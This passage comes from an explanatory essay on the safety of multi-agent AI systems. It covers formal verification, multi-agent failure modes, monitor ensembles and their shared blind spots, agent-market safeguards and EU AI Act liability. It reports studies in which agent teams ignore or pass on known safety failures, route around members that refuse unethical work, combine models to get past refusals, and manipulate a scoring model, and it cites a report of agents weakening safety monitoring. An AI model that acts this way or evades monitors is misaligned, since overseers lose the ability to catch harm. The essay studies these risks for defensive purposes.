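The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on this approach, called Safeguarded AI. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped the part that would have developed machine learning for this purpose because Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway.

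The programme now focuses on mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann is now its director, and Dalrymple is its technical adviser. The Signal project supports his expectation, since its agents ran on Google's Gemini models. But people can state many cybersecurity requirements precisely, so success there would not show that the approach works for AI systems in general.

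### Harm that nobody can specify

Harm to people is much harder to specify than a temperature limit. To prove that an AI system giving medical advice never harms a patient, developers would need a definition of harm that covered false reassurance as well as a wrong dose. They would also need a world model that predicted how each patient's body would respond and whether the patient would follow the advice. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even with ordinary software, designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it.

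This is a convincing objection to a guarantee for the whole medical system, but developers can still verify narrow parts of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model needs only enough detail for its specification and intended use. For example, developers don't need to model the patient's behaviour to prove that the software never recommends more than a listed maximum dose, though doctors still have to choose the right maximum.

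### Which modules developers can verify

Developers can most easily verify a module that is ordinary software with a precise task, such as converting units, enforcing permissions or encrypting messages. If a module is a large neural network, they can often check each of its outputs instead. For example, they can use Lean to check a language model's proofs, or multiply the proposed factors to check a factorisation.

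They can also put a verified safeguard around a network. For the chemical tank, a language model could plan the heating schedule while a small verified program turned the heater off at 97 °C. The proof would hold for any plan, as long as the model could not bypass the program.

The financial-report team described earlier has several kinds of modules. Suppose its designer added a unit-conversion program, a permission check and a router.

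| Module | What a proof could establish | What tests or people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unit converter | It multiplies by 1,000 whenever the unit is "thousands" | Whether Agent C copied the right heading |
| Permission check | Only approved agents can use the payment tool | Whether people approved the right agents |
| Router | Every request goes to exactly one listed agent | Whether that agent is the best choice |
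| Agent A, which writes the summary | Every figure in the summary appears in the other agents' results, if software rejects summaries that break this rule | Whether the summary is fair and complete |

Developers would still have to test Agent C's reading of the filings, because they have no formal definition of the right heading for every possible layout.

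## Who can oversee a system whose abilities come from the combination?

Developers can prove a unit converter correct and test a document reader on thousands of filings, but they can't infer from either result what a team of agents will do. A team may have abilities that none of its members has, and small errors can grow as they pass from agent to agent. A company that owns every part can at least test and monitor the combination. If the parts have different owners, perhaps nobody can see the whole system or has a duty to check it. Drexler proposes making the whole system trustworthy by giving its parts opposed roles, while Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for the market where agents interact.

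### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, like two delivery robots that each wait for the other to move. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete, as when pricing programs all keep their prices high. The paper also identifies seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

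| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent withholds or misstates something that others need to know |
| Network effects | An error or a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent |
| Selection pressures | Competition rewards agents that behave badly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a feedback loop, as in a sudden market crash |
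| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot rely on each other's promises, or make threats that nobody can call off |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers combine several agents, or use one to reach the others |

An experiment illustrates how errors build up. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6% per rewrite, which a developer who tested only one might accept. Newer models would probably lose less.

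Combining models can also defeat their safeguards. Someone with a harmful aim can give the harmless-looking parts of the work to a capable model that refuses openly harmful requests, and the rest to a weaker model that refuses very little. In one test that Hammond and colleagues cite, individual models completed a harmful programming task less than 3% of the time, while a combination of two succeeded 43% of the time, so testing the two models separately would have missed most of the danger.

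There is much less evidence that groups develop goals of their own. Hammond and colleagues call this risk speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no group of advanced AI agents whose collective goals or abilities posed an obvious danger.

### A team that was less careful than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents is as careful as a single agent running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

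The two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, and would miss at least half of the cases.

A single agent wrote the whole program, while in the team a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from the same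 model's results on another team task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams ran the complete program less often, so they discovered fewer of its failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. Controlling for these behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage over the team from 24 points to 4. However, the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. The explanation also fit the news task less well.

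Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, let it change any module, and have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents. This is easy to arrange in a team with one owner, but in a network with many owners, nobody can appoint such an agent, and few companies would let it rewrite their code.

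All the models in the study were versions of Claude. The lower score also resulted partly from a choice to save money, since no program could meet both goals. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that no study of this kind has shown that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

A team can also work around a careful member. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents write business proposals, some of which invited unethical methods. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

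### When agents follow the majority

Agents can also reinforce one another's errors by conforming. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions, A or B. One agent at a time learned what all the others supported and then chose again. Its chance of choosing A closely followed the formula

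P = ½ (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The group's opinion, m, is 1 if everyone supports A and −1 if everyone supports B. The model's own leaning towards A is h, and β is the strength of its tendency to conform.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If 90% of the group supports B, an agent chooses A only 6% of the time. A group that starts this way will usually stay with B for a long time, even though every member leans towards A. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs allowed a group to get stuck like this.

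Temporary pressure from outside can push a group into the same state. De Marzo and colleagues say that a small number of hostile agents can do this, but their main example added 35 hostile agents to a group of 50. The agents also had no memory between turns and only stated opinions. Agents that can look up facts or test their answers may be harder to mislead.

### Drexler's division of roles

Under the division of roles that Drexler outlines in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a city that wanted to shorten hospital waiting times might proceed like this:

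1. Several AI systems compete to produce the best plan.
2. Other systems criticise the plans and explain the trade-offs, and city officials choose one.
3. Specialised systems carry it out as bounded tasks. One might have a month and $50,000 to redesign the appointment schedule, with no access to medical records.
4. Independent monitors compare the results with the plan, and the officials revise it if necessary.

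A planner's harmful proposal would have to get past its rivals, the critics and the officials. Drexler concludes that trust can come from this structure, without a guarantee that every component is reliable. He expects collusion to be difficult because the components have opposed jobs, different training and limited means of communication.

The sepsis experiment partly supports him, because a change in structure made teams of the same models much more careful. But the reviewers were also supposed to look for faults, and they did not reliably help. The agent that did help had authority over the whole program as well as instructions to look for faults. The officials' role depends on them continuing to use their own judgement despite pressure to remove people from decisions.

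Hammond and colleagues note that many safety schemes assume the overseer and the system it oversees will not collude, and that few researchers have tested this assumption. They also found that a model may attack its overseer. They trained a small language model on documents that described ways to manipulate other models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it expected the scorer to be another model, and never when it expected a human. The model was old and had learned the method from the researchers, so the 4% is a poor guide to how often current systems would do this.

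Monitors also need protection from ordinary agents. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Three monitors with one blind spot

Opposed roles can also fail without any collusion, if the critics overlook the same things. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a fault is

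0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If they share a base model and have exactly the same blind spots, all three miss 10%, and the second and third monitors add nothing.

Real monitors are likely to fall somewhere in between. Let c be the share of faults in a blind spot common to all three, and let q be each monitor's chance of missing any other fault, independently of the rest. All three then miss a share of

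c + (1 − c)q³

In the table, q varies so that each monitor still misses 10% overall.

| Faults in the shared blind spot | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

If the three monitors share a blind spot that covers only 1% of faults, they miss about eleven times as many faults as they would if their misses were independent. Adding more monitors of the same kind cannot bring the miss rate below c, the fraction of faults in the shared blind spot.

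Buying the monitors from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed in their errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better monitors may be less independent.

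GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also tend to make similar errors when they forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would reduce the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. Part of the correlation may come from surprising events, which would make any group of forecasters wrong together.

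The rule for combining the monitors also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A model that is alone in being right loses a majority vote, but a developer using several monitors can investigate whenever any one of them raises an alarm. This leads to more false alarms. If three monitors each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions, independently of one another, people will have to investigate about 14% of harmless actions.

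No such rule helps with a fault that every monitor misses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that an error shared by all the judges causes no disagreement between them, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Drexler's claim therefore holds only to the extent that the components fail in different ways. Combining different kinds of check is probably more effective than adding language models, because a permission program, a proof checker and a human reviewer are unlikely to share all of a model's blind spots. Developers can also plant known faults and count how many get past every check. To be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 0.1% of such faults, they would need to plant about 3,000 and have the checks catch every one. The result would cover only the kinds of fault they had thought of.

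### Four layers of protection for a network

Drexler's structure needs someone to assign the roles. For networks that nobody designs, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules under which agents interact | Limited access to the outside world, verified identities, automatic halts |
| Safety of individual agents | Set a minimum standard for taking part | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, alignment |
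| Monitoring and oversight | Detect new problems and respond | Live risk monitoring, independent overseers, test attacks |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, agents would work in a controlled environment and reach outside data only through approved connections. People would confirm important actions, such as payments, before they took effect. If agents requested a million such actions a day and each check took a minute, the market would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues admit that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

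Other rules would make harmful behaviour expensive. An agent that added repetitive text to a shared database would pay a higher fee, because the text would make searching harder for everyone else. An agent would also deposit a bond before taking on a high-risk task, and lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent can gain $10,000 by cheating, keeps the money even if it is caught, and has a 20% chance of losing its bond. Cheating loses money on average only if the bond is larger than $50,000.

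Bonds and reputations work only if agents cannot escape their past by changing names. Each agent would therefore have a cryptographic identity linked to its legal owner, and any agents it created would be traceable to the same owner. A tamper-proof record of transactions and decisions would help investigators trace harm to its source.

Automatic halts would resemble those on stock exchanges. A sudden rise in transactions might first trigger higher fees or limits on certain agents, and then, if the problem spread, a pause of the whole market. Agents could learn to stay just below a known limit, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep some triggers secret. Shutting down one agent would also require a record of the work it had delegated, because other agents might otherwise continue that work.

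Tomašev and colleagues say that the layers will provide strong protection if their failures are largely uncorrelated. The three monitors had to meet the same condition, and this design could easily fail to meet it. AI systems would judge whether agents had fulfilled their contracts, watch for collusion and carry out test attacks. If they all ran on the same few base models as the agents, one blind spot could weaken several layers at once. The central parts of the market would also be a target, because whoever captured them could disable the safeguards.

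Owners also need a reason to join. Safety checks cost money, so an agent that skips them can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues hope buyers will pay more for certified agents but admit that risks are hard to estimate in advance. They also say many of their measures still need development.

### Who would notice a patchwork AGI?

A company can run a set of tests on a single model and compare the results with a definition of AGI. The patchwork AGI hypothesis makes this much harder, because the network might become general without anyone having built it as one system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

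- Groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental work.
- The most complex tasks that the best groups can complete become harder over time.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability more often.
- Some agents form a stable group that exchanges large amounts of information, which Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core".
- Problem-solving ability suddenly rises while the group gathers resources and coordinates more closely.

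None of these signs is enough alone. The financial-report team already does something that none of its members can do with its own tools, but it has only one skill. A busy group of agents might just be exchanging routine orders. The range of tasks is the most important sign because it is part of the definition of AGI, but it is the hardest to measure. There are about 41 billion ways to choose a team of four from 1,000 agents, so testers could not try them all and would have to study the teams that form.

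When no one owns the whole network, each possible observer sees only part of it.

| Observer | What it could see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to its own models | Work done by other models |
| Orchestrator's owner | The tasks it assigns and the results | How other companies' agents produce those results |
| Cloud computing company | How much computing its customers use | The purpose of the work, and activity on other clouds |
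| Operator of a registered market | Dealings between registered agents | Agents that deal with each other elsewhere |

The market operator would have the best view, but only if the market existed and most agents had to use it. Publishing a standard such as A2A does not give the publisher access to the messages. Without a shared market, companies would have to pool their records, which contain trade secrets and customers' private data. A regulator with the power to demand those records could combine them, but would probably learn of a sudden change only after it happened.

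### Who is responsible when the parts have different makers?

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to the companies that supply and use AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026. Duties for many high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Companies that develop general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

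The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications among its high-risk uses. A recruitment company might build such a product from another developer's language model and a third company's document reader, then sell it to an employer.

| Company | Main duties under the Act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model, have a copyright policy, summarise the training content and inform companies that build on the model | August 2025 |
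| Recruitment company | Manage risks, test the product, keep records and make human oversight possible | December 2027 |
| Maker of the document reader | Agree in writing what information and help it will give the recruitment company | December 2027 |
| Employer | Follow the instructions, monitor the product and assign competent people to oversee it | December 2027 |

Article 53 requires the model developer to give the recruitment company enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet its own legal duties. The information must include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the technical requirements for integrating it, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers can protect trade secrets. Those that release models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless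 the model poses a systemic risk.

This list would help the recruitment company test its product, but the model developer does not have to report in it how the model behaves in a team with other agents. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. These duties concern the model, so the recruitment company still has to find any faults caused by its own combination of parts.

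A business takes on the provider's duties if it sells another company's system under its own name, substantially modifies it or adapts it for a high-risk use, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). An employer that turned a general office assistant into a tool for sorting job applications could therefore have the same duties as the recruitment company.

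Regulators can obtain some information that companies cannot. Under the original wording of *Article 75, EU AI Act*, a national authority that cannot get the information it needs about a model can ask the EU's AI Office, which must supply what is relevant within 30 days. The AI Office can also order inspections and impose daily penalties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These powers help when officials know which model and product to investigate.

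A network formed for a single job is a harder case. An orchestrator might hire agents from fifty companies this week and from fifty others next week. The Act places duties on whoever supplies or uses a system, but the network as a whole may have no supplier. Tomašev and colleagues compare the problem to company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single legal entity. Unlike a firm, however, a temporary network has no directors, assets or registered address. Bonds and insurance could compensate victims but would not give anyone control over the network.

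The law could make the orchestrator's owner liable for any harm the job causes, whichever agent caused it. The owner could then recover the cost from its suppliers under their contracts. Victims would not have to identify the faulty step, which investigators often cannot do even with a full trace. The owner would also have a strong reason to test combinations and to refuse agents that kept poor records. This rule would not work for a network without an orchestrator, where agents hire one another directly. There, the law could make each agent's owner liable for harm caused by work its agent delegates, but a long chain of small companies might still leave nobody able to pay for serious harm.
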